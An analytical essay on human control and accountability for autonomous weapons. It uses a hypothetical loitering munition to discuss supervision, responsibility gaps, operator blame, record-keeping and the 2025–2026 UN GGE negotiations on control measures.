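Suppose a commander can send the same munition over open sea, with a target profile for missile boats, or to the edge of a town, with a target profile for armoured vehicles. One civilian vessel enters the sea area every ten hours, and 60 civilian vehicles enter the area near the town every hour. In both places, the software wrongly identifies 3 per cent of civilian objects as targets. The commander has confirmed that no civilian objects are present at launch. These numbers are invented.

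| Search | Civilian objects entering | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes over open sea | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Six hours over open sea | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 20 minutes near the town | 20 | 0.6 |
| Six hours near the town | 360 | 11 |

Six hours at sea produce far fewer false alarms than 20 minutes near the town, so the choice of place matters more here than the time limit. Even the short search near the town has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In the long search there, a false alarm is almost certain unless the munition finds a real target first. If one military vehicle arrives every two hours and the software detects 95 per cent of them, the first alarm will be false about four times in five.

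Boulanin and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the law. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need live supervision in narrow circumstances, if the other limits make its user certain enough that it won't endanger protected people or objects. For example, a user may reasonably assume that everything matching the profile of a naval vessel is a military objective and will stay one during a short search. Where civilians are concentrated and circumstances change quickly, the user cannot rely on planning assumptions alone, so Boulanin and colleagues call for live supervision and limits on area and time.

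The commander's main tasks for a 20-minute search over open sea are therefore to check shipping, confirm the profile and set a timer. If the search lasts six hours near the town, someone also needs to watch the area and be able to stop the munition. If the munition can't send pictures and no other aircraft is available to watch, the commander should shorten the search drastically and move it away from the road, or not launch.

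Limits work without a radio link, so they still apply when jamming cuts off a supervisor. But controls on the environment may depend on civilians heeding warnings that they never receive or cannot obey. Armies have marked minefields with signs and fences for decades, but these have not protected civilians well enough. Many mines also stay active for years, so no commander could predict who would come near them. They are an extreme example of a weapon that keeps operating after the information behind the decision to use it is out of date.

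### Must someone judge close to the attack?

Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. Wood compares this to setting a thermostat, which lets someone control the heating without approving each change. In Wood's view, commanders control a weapon if they understand it, can reasonably foresee what it will do, and set limits that make it carry out their intentions. Wood borrows a distinction to argue that people are needed in the "policy loop", where they set the rules for a weapon's attacks, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

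Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be in the field. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks produce little vibration.

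Wood thinks a rule requiring direct human control over every individual attack would amount to a ban. It would prohibit missile defences that few people object to, and might also cover older weapons that scatter several warheads, because nobody controls exactly where each one lands. Wood also thinks an autonomous weapon can leave more of the decision to people than software that recommends targets. The weapon "extends" the will of a commander who has thought through the attack, whereas an analyst who defers to recommendations "offloads" the decision to a machine. The comparison is fair when the commander is careful and the analyst is hurried, but a commander may also copy last week's limits without thinking, and an analyst may check every recommendation.

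The weakness of Wood's account is that it makes control compatible with almost any result. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though with gross negligence, and that a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer can still have had meaningful control. This account helps identify who is responsible, but people also want control to serve as a fail-safe. A weapon that nobody can stop has no fail-safe unless it can abort the attack itself.

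On the other side, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross president have jointly called for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation", as JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports. Supporters of this view think that the law requires judgements about particular circumstances, and that people cannot make these judgements hours before they know the target or its surroundings.

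Tim McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, takes a position between the two. People must be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations in an operation, but international humanitarian law specifies no particular type or degree of intervention. On this view, the same unsupervised weapon might be lawful at sea but unlawful near a town.

Part of the dispute is about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. Others think an attack begins each time the weapon detects or selects a target. If it begins at activation, the commander must make the main legal judgements before launch, which fits Wood's position. But the attack then lasts for the whole search, and so does the duty to cancel it if the target turns out to be civilian.

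That duty applies when the problem "becomes apparent". A commander with no link to the weapon may never learn about a civilian lorry and, on a narrow reading, would break no rule by failing to save it. However, attackers must also take all feasible precautions when choosing their weapons. If a munition with a camera link is available, using one without a link for a six-hour search near a town would be hard to justify. In practice, the law may therefore require supervision in some attacks without requiring it for every weapon.

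American military thinking has also begun to focus more on earlier decisions. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process and not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation. Defining it this way would help expose weak decisions before launch. But a policy that no longer covered what operators can do after activation might also make it easier to leave out a recall link needed for a long search.

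### Command and advance directives

Two proposals would replace continuous control with command. Hepworth and colleagues base "meaningful human command" on mission command, a military philosophy in which commanders set the aim and subordinates choose the means. They cite four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring the situation and progress.

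A commander can carry out the first three before launching the munition, but the fourth continues during the mission. If the munition sends back no data and no one else is watching, the commander can't monitor how the order is carried out. A human patrol sent to destroy armoured vehicles might hold fire because a wedding party had arrived, even if its orders didn't mention weddings. The munition would do so only if its designers had given it a rule or classifier that covered the situation.

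Devitt's advance control directive would set out in detail what commanders had authorised. Devitt also proposes simulations that slow down fast weapons, and that speed up slow ones so that people can see hours of operation at a pace that holds their attention. For swarms, simulations would show how results vary across many runs. People would also work with the weapon in exercises and trials before accepting responsibility for it.

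For the search near the town, a commander might watch a hundred simulated six-hour flights in an afternoon, with buses, tractors and ambulances arriving at different times. If the munition struck a civilian vehicle in 30 of them, the commander would have a much clearer reason to refuse the mission than a general warning would give. The directive could then list where the munition may operate, for how long at most, and which events cancel the authorisation.

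Devitt proposes a method for drawing up directives but does not specify the legal or ethical limits they should contain. Simulations include only events that someone has thought of or a model can generate. A directive is therefore good evidence that people deliberated, but weaker evidence that they foresaw what happened.

### When the scene or the software changes

Suppose a commander follows Wood's advice and sends the anti-tank weapon over farmland at night. Rain is due the next morning, so the farmers harvest overnight, and a combine harvester enters the area an hour after launch. Limiting the weapon to night use was sensible, but the fields are no longer empty. If nobody can recall the weapon, the farmer's safety depends on luck or on another limit, such as a 20-minute search time, which would have ended the search before the harvester arrived.

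A supervisor with a clear picture could stop the attack, which gives live judgement the advantage here, but only if the link works and there is enough time. If jamming cuts the link just before the harvester appears, neither the supervisor nor the commander can intervene. A rule requiring live supervision would therefore need to require the weapon to end its search whenever the link failed. The more that might change during the search, the less dependable advance limits are and the more valuable supervision becomes, though a commander may need both near a town.

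Altered software creates a different problem, because it can increase false alarms even when the commander's order and the map stay the same. Suppose engineers retrain the munition to recognise vehicles under camouflage nets. It now detects 98 per cent of military vehicles instead of 95 per cent, but it also flags 6 per cent of civilian vehicles instead of 3 per cent, because it mistakes trailers under tarpaulins for targets. This doubles the expected number of false alarms.

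Limits on area and duration still help after such an update, but limits based on target type may no longer work as the commander expects. Supervision also becomes less effective, because operators have learned to look for the old version's mistakes. An operator who can see the trailer still has a chance to save it.

The German research institute GIGA argues that machine-learning systems evolve unpredictably during deployment, which makes earlier legal reviews meaningless. This is a strong objection to weapons that continue learning in the field, and Wood would not use such weapons either. But it does not apply to all machine-learning systems. Engineers can train a network, freeze it and change it only by releasing a new version, which lawyers and testers can examine.

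Trabucco expects commanders to arrange legal reviews of "substantially altered" systems where necessary. Deciding which changes are substantial is difficult, especially when drone makers update their software often. A practical rule would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and return the weapon to the reviewers if its error rates exceed the limits they approved or its default behaviour changes. New functions would still need new tests.

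Testers should compare each version with the one the lawyers reviewed, not just with the previous version. Ten updates that each raise the false-alarm rate by a tenth would take it from 3 per cent to nearly 8 per cent, even if each change seemed minor. The launch order should also identify the software version, so that the commander can check whether the munition on the launcher still runs the version that passed the review.

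## Accountability: whether a decision can be traced to a person

The software version on a launch order matters most after an attack goes wrong. Suppose the loitering munition with the retrained classifier searches farmland, mistakes a trailer under a tarpaulin for an armoured vehicle under a camouflage net, and kills the farmer beside it. The engineers had written in their test report that the new version flagged twice as many civilian vehicles as the old one. The report never reached the commander, who believed the munition could tell trailers from military vehicles and ordered a six-hour search. The operator could recall the munition but received no pictures from it.

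An assessor judges accountability by asking whether investigators could find one person who understood the weapon, had the power to influence what it did, and can answer for the farmer's death. The engineers understood the weapon, the commander had the power to influence it, and the operator was nearest to the event, but no one met all three conditions.

### What the law requires

The GGE agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", so the law has to hold a person or a state accountable. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how it might do so. State responsibility covers any breach of a state's international obligations by people whose conduct counts as the state's own. Criminal responsibility covers only certain serious violations, and a prosecutor has to prove what the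 accused intended and knew. Command responsibility is a form of criminal responsibility for superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

| Form | Who answers | Main requirements | The farmer's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal liability** | The person who committed or took part in a war crime | A prohibited act, with the required intent and knowledge | Unlikely, since nobody meant to hit a farmer or knew that the munition would |
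| **Command responsibility** | A commander | Subordinates committed a crime; the commander knew or should have known, and did not prevent or punish it | Unlikely, since no subordinate committed a crime and a munition cannot commit one |
| **State responsibility** | The state | A breach of an international obligation by someone acting for the state | Possible, if the armed forces failed to take feasible precautions |

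The mental requirement is the main obstacle to a prosecution. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that in the Katanga case the court kept to a strict reading, which excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk.

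Suppose the commander had read the test report and launched anyway. If the report predicted a wrong strike in one flight out of 20, the commander took a risk, which would not be enough to show knowledge under the statute. If it predicted one in nearly every flight, a prosecutor could use that figure to argue that the commander knew a wrong strike would occur in the ordinary course of events, which the statute treats as knowledge.

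A lower threshold might not change much. According to the Asser Institute, Marta Bo concluded in 2021 that even *dolus eventualis* would be hard to establish in most cases where people and machines work together, because relying on the machine changes what people perceive and expect.

Any weapon that attacks unless somebody vetoes it raises the separate question of whether an operator is liable for failing to act. Suppose an operator sees an ambulance on the screen and deliberately doesn't press the abort button. The Rome Statute prohibits directing an attack against civilians, and it is unclear whether doing nothing counts as directing one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that liability for omissions seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. The parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I are defined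 that way, since they require death or serious injury. The operator's guilt may therefore depend on which definition the court applies and whether its legal system treats an omission like an act.

The duty to take precautions is the rule that best fits what went wrong on the farm. But Bo and colleagues note that breaching this duty is not in itself a crime under international law. The state may be responsible for a breach, though an accident is not necessarily one, and a national military court might punish the commander for negligence under its own law. States must also prevent and suppress violations, a duty that the policy debate on these weapons has treated only superficially, according to an article by SIPRI researchers for the ICRC (2023).

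### The responsibility gap

In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes the legal form of the "responsibility gap", a phrase from a broader argument about machines that learn. In this form, no one has the guilty mind that the crime requires if an algorithm carries out the prohibited act or a person does so relying on an algorithm.

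Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle explains how we normally assign blame for machines. Someone who uses a candle properly is responsible if the house burns down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating instructions, which give the user control by explaining what the product will do.

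Learning machines remove that boundary. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, uses them to judge new terrain, and drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Some machines learn by trial and error while in use, so they have to make mistakes to improve. As a machine's surroundings shape more of its behaviour, its makers control less of that behaviour, until nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that morality and law would have to adapt.

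Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached the opposite conclusion about weapons. The example is an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, which deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has reasons for doing so, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths in it. Without such a person, we treat our enemies like vermin.
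2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander did not control the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
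5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery in this respect. A machine with something like goals of its own is different. Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that the adults in charge do not control each act, but not mature enough to bear the blame.

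The loitering munition is very different from this. Its engineers froze the classifier before release, and it hits the trailer only because a score passed a threshold. A commander who knows its error rate can fairly be held accountable for using it, as a gunner is, but the commander knows that rate only as accurately as the tests measured it.

### Can anyone fill the gap?

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This answers the objection that punishing the commander would be unfair, since the person punished has agreed to it. It would also give a minister or general a strong reason to ask about tarpaulins before signing. However, a minister can sign without getting answers,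 and one who knows nothing about the classifier can resign over the farmer's death but cannot explain it.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, holds that the argument for the gap presupposes something incoherent. There is a tension in describing a machine that makes real decisions but could never answer for them. The child soldier example shows that some people can make real decisions they cannot answer for, but it does not show that any actual weapon does.

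Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, makes a more practical objection. Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and the law does not treat an honest mistake as a war crime. He argues that the accountability gap machines create should worry us only if it is larger than the one we already accept. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that we should not treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that nobody can cleanly compare the two. Errors now tend to arise from a chain of people and machines. On the farm, the engineers accepted a threshold, the classifier misread a shape, an office failed to forward a report and a commander chose a place, so calling the result a "machine error" or a "human error" would leave out most of the causes.

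Bo's reply explains persuasively how such accidents happen, but a long chain of people makes it easier for each of them to blame someone else. Investigators therefore need a way to test whether responsibility rests with any one person.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers such a test, adapted from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold people responsible for an act if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia may fail the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. For a weapon, the first condition becomes tracking and the second becomes tracing.

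**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. One can check this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

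The munition also fails to track the commander's reasons on this farm. The commander wanted to destroy military vehicles, but the munition responds to covered shapes rather than to what makes a vehicle a lawful target, so it attacks a covered trailer as well as a covered armoured vehicle. It might track the commander's reasons well enough in a desert where only the army covers its vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can achieve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine, for example by using separate lanes to keep a self-driving car away from cyclists it cannot handle.

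**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Similarly, we hold a drunk driver responsible for having chosen to drink, even if they were incapable of driving safely at the time of the crash.

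The farm case fails this test as well. The engineers understood the classifier's weakness but assumed that commanders would deal with it. The commander accepted responsibility for the attack but overestimated what the munition could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use almost exactly this division between programmers and commanders as their example of a responsibility gap. Such a gap requires only an ordinary failure to pass on information, not a machine with goals of its own, which makes it a more pressing problem than Sparrow's bomber.

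This gap is also much easier to repair, because whether the commander is culpable may depend on who was sent the report. If the commander had received it, they would have been "in a position to understand" the risk, and ignoring the report would have been their own fault.

Mark Roorda, whose view Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, thinks that NATO's existing targeting procedures are sufficient. In his view, commanders who follow them will use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and commanders who don't are clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a procedure can guarantee understanding. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could tamper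 with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A busy commander can tick every item without being able to judge any of them. People who depend on computers may also feel less responsible for the result, regardless of the regulations.

An attack can pass both tests and still be unlawful. For example, a commander may know that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and use it for that reason. The weapon then serves the commander's purposes and the commander fully understands it, so investigators can identify whom to charge.

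### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Maintenance staff had left other valves closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. Managers had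 known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and chose not to shut the reactor down.

Elish argues that investigators who stop at the last human action miss the people who decided what the operators could see. She does not claim that the operators were blameless, since they did turn off the pumps.

In the farm case, the munition's operator is the most exposed to blame. The log would record a working recall command, a qualified person on duty and no attempt to use the command. Without pictures, the operator had no reason to recall the munition at any particular moment, but a hurried inquiry could easily overlook this and conclude that the operator failed to intervene. Before blaming an operator, investigators should establish what was on the screen, how long it was there and what the operator could have done about it. They should then ask the same questions about whoever approved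 a design that gave the operator no pictures.

The crumple zone and the responsibility gap are closely connected. If an armed force cannot find anyone who both understood and controlled a weapon, it will be under pressure to name somebody, and the operator is an easy choice because their name is already in the log.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to put a number on how much a person contributes. They measure causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on outcomes, as distinct from a duty on paper or legal guilt. For a weapon whose software classifies objects and whose operator decides whether to attack them, the formula is:

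operator's share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two outcomes has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once we know the machine's classification. The formula gives the proportion of the result that the classification leaves undetermined.

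Suppose the machine recommends attacking half of all objects. If the operator always follows it, knowing the recommendation tells us the outcome, so nothing remains and the operator scores 0. If the operator departs from it 10 per cent of the time in both directions, the weapon still attacks half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is:

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

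The operator's share is about 0.47, even though the operator agrees with the machine nine times out of ten, because entropy rises steeply once an outcome stops being certain. Other kinds of behaviour give stranger results.

| Operator's behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 |
| Rejects 10% of recommended attacks, never adds one | 0.24 |
| Departs from 10% of recommendations after careful study | 0.47 |
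| Departs from 10% of recommendations at random | 0.47 |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the machine recommends | 0 |

The formula measures an operator's independence from the machine, not their judgement. An operator who disagrees at random scores as well as one who disagrees for good reasons, and one who decides by coin toss gets full marks. The formula can also underrate good operators. If an operator carefully checks every object against separate evidence and the machine happens to be right each time, the two will always agree and the operator will score 0, the same as someone who approves everything without checking. An assessor therefore also needs to plant errors, to see whether the operator disagrees with the machine when it is wrong.

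Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simulated weapon with an ideally rational operator. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, even though the operator had the final word on every attack. Keeping a person in the loop can therefore leave that person with a formal duty but very little influence. Douer and Meyer warn that holding such a person responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability. The operator's share is larger when the operator has information the machine lacks, which is another reason to give supervisors a separate source of evidence.

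The model also gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it, because it ignores time and assumes that the operator decides every case. It therefore misses that when the operator does not answer, the attack goes ahead only in the second case. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot establish who was responsible for the death of one farmer.

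### The records an investigation needs

Tracing a decision to a person takes evidence about the particular attack. Bo and colleagues think autonomous weapons could make investigations harder, because nobody can fully explain some of the software, but also easier, because machines can keep digital logs. They add that the practical effect is not well understood. The gaps in the table are what we would expect for a weapon like the munition.

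| Record | What it can establish | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon's log and sensor data** | What the munition detected and how it scored the object | The strike destroys the munition, and without a link no copy survives |
| **Software version and training data** | Whether the same version would flag the trailer again | An update has replaced the version, or nobody recorded which one was on board |
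| **Test reports and legal review** | Who knew about the weakness, and whom they told | A manufacturer or ministry keeps them confidential |
| **Orders** | Who approved the area, duration and target type, and on what information | The order survives, but not the maps and warnings behind it |
| **Interface records** | What the operator saw and did, second by second | The system logs commands but not the screen |
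| **Evidence from the site** | What the weapon hit and whom it killed | Nobody can reach the place, or nobody goes to look |

Some of these records are much more useful together. With both the picture that the munition took and the exact software version, investigators can rerun the software on the picture, then remove the tarpaulin from it and see whether the alarm disappears. They can't rerun a soldier's decision this way. A weapon that keeps learning in the field loses this advantage, because the version that made the mistake may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

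A replay would show why the munition attacked the trailer, but not who decided that flagging 6 per cent of civilian vehicles was acceptable. To establish that, investigators need a record of who made each important choice, when they made it and what information they had. Engineers often record a threshold's value but not who accepted it.

An assessor can check this before the weapon enters service. After an exercise, the assessor picks one strike and asks a team that took no part in it to work only from the stored records. The team must find out who set the threshold, who knew the false-alarm rate, who chose the area and whether the operator could have stopped the attack. Any question the team cannot answer after an exercise will be harder to answer after a real attack, when memories differ and some of the people involved have reasons to keep quiet.

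## What states have agreed to require

Armed forces are more likely to keep such records if they are required to. States have come closest to a shared obligation in the control measures that the GGE negotiated between 2024 and 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, but the report is not binding and omits some of those measures.

### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

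Under the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through five measures, among others. Each applies to different functions and stages of a weapon's life.

| Measure | Functions it governs | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics | Classification, engagement | Command |
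| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Classification (types), navigation (area), engagement (number); duration limits all three | Design, command |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without a person | All the machine's functions | Design, operation |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | Mainly engagement | Design, operation |
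| A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only | Navigation, classification | Command |

For the loitering munition, a person would have to judge whether attacking vehicles in the valley was lawful, so a match with the target profile would not be enough. The commander would set the area, the search time and the type of target. If the munition's software learned in flight, it would not be allowed to extend the attacks from armoured vehicles to lorries.

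However, the draft accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead of a means for people to deactivate the weapon, so a munition with a timer and no radio link could comply. It also contained no figures. According to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's last session, the Red Cross delegate pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration. A commander who allowed a six-hour search near a town would therefore have met the requirement to limit duration. A critic would have to argue that nobody could adequately anticipate the effects of such a search.

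Under the draft, states should also conduct legal reviews of new weapons, repeat the reviews after modifications that significantly affect how the weapons identify, select and engage targets, test the weapons in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators. They should reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft included no way to measure whether supervisors catch errors.

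### What delegations disputed

By July 2026 the list had shrunk to four items. It no longer included the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC complained about this omission. The remaining limits still included a reference to geographical scope.

Delegations then spent much of the last session arguing about whether the listed measures were compulsory. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel regarded them as practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted the words "where appropriate" added. The Red Cross considered them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Pakistan also preferred binding language but suggested, as a compromise, that if the measures could not be made mandatory, they should not be made optional either.

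The United States considered three measures always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It wanted to require others, such as deactivation and intervention during an attack, only "to the extent feasible". On one point it wanted stricter wording than the draft, which required only that those responsible be able to limit a weapon's effects. The US delegate objected that people must actually limit the effects where the rules require it, and that being able to do so is not enough to satisfy the law.

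**Legal assessment.** The US delegation wanted people to assess expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage instead of "legal obligations". This would give a commander something more concrete to estimate, but an estimate of harm doesn't establish that the target is lawful. China called "responsible" a subjective word and thought states should interpret their own legal obligations, but said it could be flexible. The United Arab Emirates could accept a reference to ethics if the text clearly separated ethical considerations from legal duties.

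The Chair had removed the number of attacks from the list of limits on the operation. Denmark welcomed this, while Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross wanted the words restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number, but argued that limiting how many attacks a weapon may make before someone reauthorises it is a practical way to keep it within the commander's intentions. China wanted to keep only the types of target and found the references to duration and geographical scope too limiting, although those are the limits that protect civilians most when no one can supervise the weapon.

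The measure on **mission parameters** was the most contested. The United States saw legal and practical problems with it. China feared that it would imply constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation in advance. Israel wanted to bar only changes that violated international humanitarian law. Belgium thought the wording too weak because it would let any human authorise a change, including someone at the manufacturer, and wanted it to specify a person operating the system.

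**Deactivation.** The US delegation opposed the phrase "in a timely manner" because the law sets no general time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed that people neutralise or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. It based this proposal on a rule on mines in one of the convention's existing protocols. China wanted designers to include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and pointed out that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection.

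A munition in the sixth hour of its search still serves its military purpose, so the American wording on deactivation would not protect a farmer who had just driven into the area. But the American delegation also proposed a measure for such cases, in reply to Ireland's concern about long gaps between a human judgement and its effects. People would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. What this requires depends largely on when an assessor judges feasibility. Recalling a munition that has no communications link is not feasible after launch, but including a link in its design may well have been.

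### Is a judgement before launch enough?

The same disagreement arose over the general paragraph on human control (paragraph 36 when the session opened). The Chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with humanitarian law.

Pakistan thought this condition could replace control. A state might satisfy the paragraph by predicting in good faith, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Norway also objected that a determination before activation is not always enough.

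Israel objected for the opposite reason, arguing that the law does not require a human determination for each use. Finland supported the Chair's version and objected to an Irish alternative that seemed to require people to be able to intervene throughout the operation. Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, whereas an autonomous weapon's own software could abort an attack at any time. However, the software might repeat the mistake that began the attack.

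### The report adopted in September 2026

Human Rights Watch reports that the GGE's final meeting, on 4 September, ran into the early hours of the 5th after the Chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegations could finish. The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The central requirement is that "control and human judgement" ensure compliance with the law. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Italy described the adopted version as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript. Under this description, a commander who sets limits before launch may satisfy the requirement without supervising the weapon. The Chair said the report also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and its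 anticipated effects.

Several other provisions had gone:

- **Design and development.** Under the December draft, states had to take its prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of these weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains no references to design and development. This matters for the loitering munition, because the decision to build it without a camera link largely determines what its operators can do.
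- **Ethical considerations.** The duty to give them due regard disappeared, which leaves the legal assessment.
- **Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.** These words were not in the December draft. They appeared in the July version, and the ICRC urged states to keep them because they helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The Chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not see them as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning, and tried to clarify them. They did not survive. Without traceability, the report gives less support to anyone asking who set a classifier's threshold.
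- **Mission parameters.** On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still interpreting this provision for the record. By the following week, France listed limits on changes that a system makes to its own parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report.

France also listed legal reviews of modified weapons, technical details of testing and the practical side of accountability. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Governments have therefore yet to agree on cases like the munition with the retrained classifier.

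The Chair had already removed a separate paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

It is unclear how far the report's legal scope narrowed. Human Rights Watch says it was reduced from all international law to international humanitarian law only. The Chair, summarising the adopted text, referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict" in connection with control. Norway had said that a similar American proposal would also cover human rights law where that law applies in war. If the Chair's summary follows the text closely, the scope narrowed less than Human Rights Watch suggests, at least for the paragraph on control.

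### Who should decide what control consists of

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but would let each state decide its "specific forms and methods". According to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that force causes.

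Türkiye joined the consensus with more detailed conditions. According to the United Nations transcript, it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase, and it said a weapon may carry out functions such as navigation and self-protection autonomously, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Navigation raises little difficulty under this reading, but self-protection may mean firing at something, so an assessor would still need to know what the authorisation covered. Türkiye added that the word "must" in the report reflects only obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

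According to the Lieber Institute, the United States had long opposed fixed formulas for human control, but it praised the adopted paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. It wants experts to keep working out how existing law applies, perhaps in legal and technical subgroups, and states to share information about their practice. China argued during the negotiations that human control should be the core element and preferred the older word order, but it opposed several of the concrete limits that would have put such control into effect.

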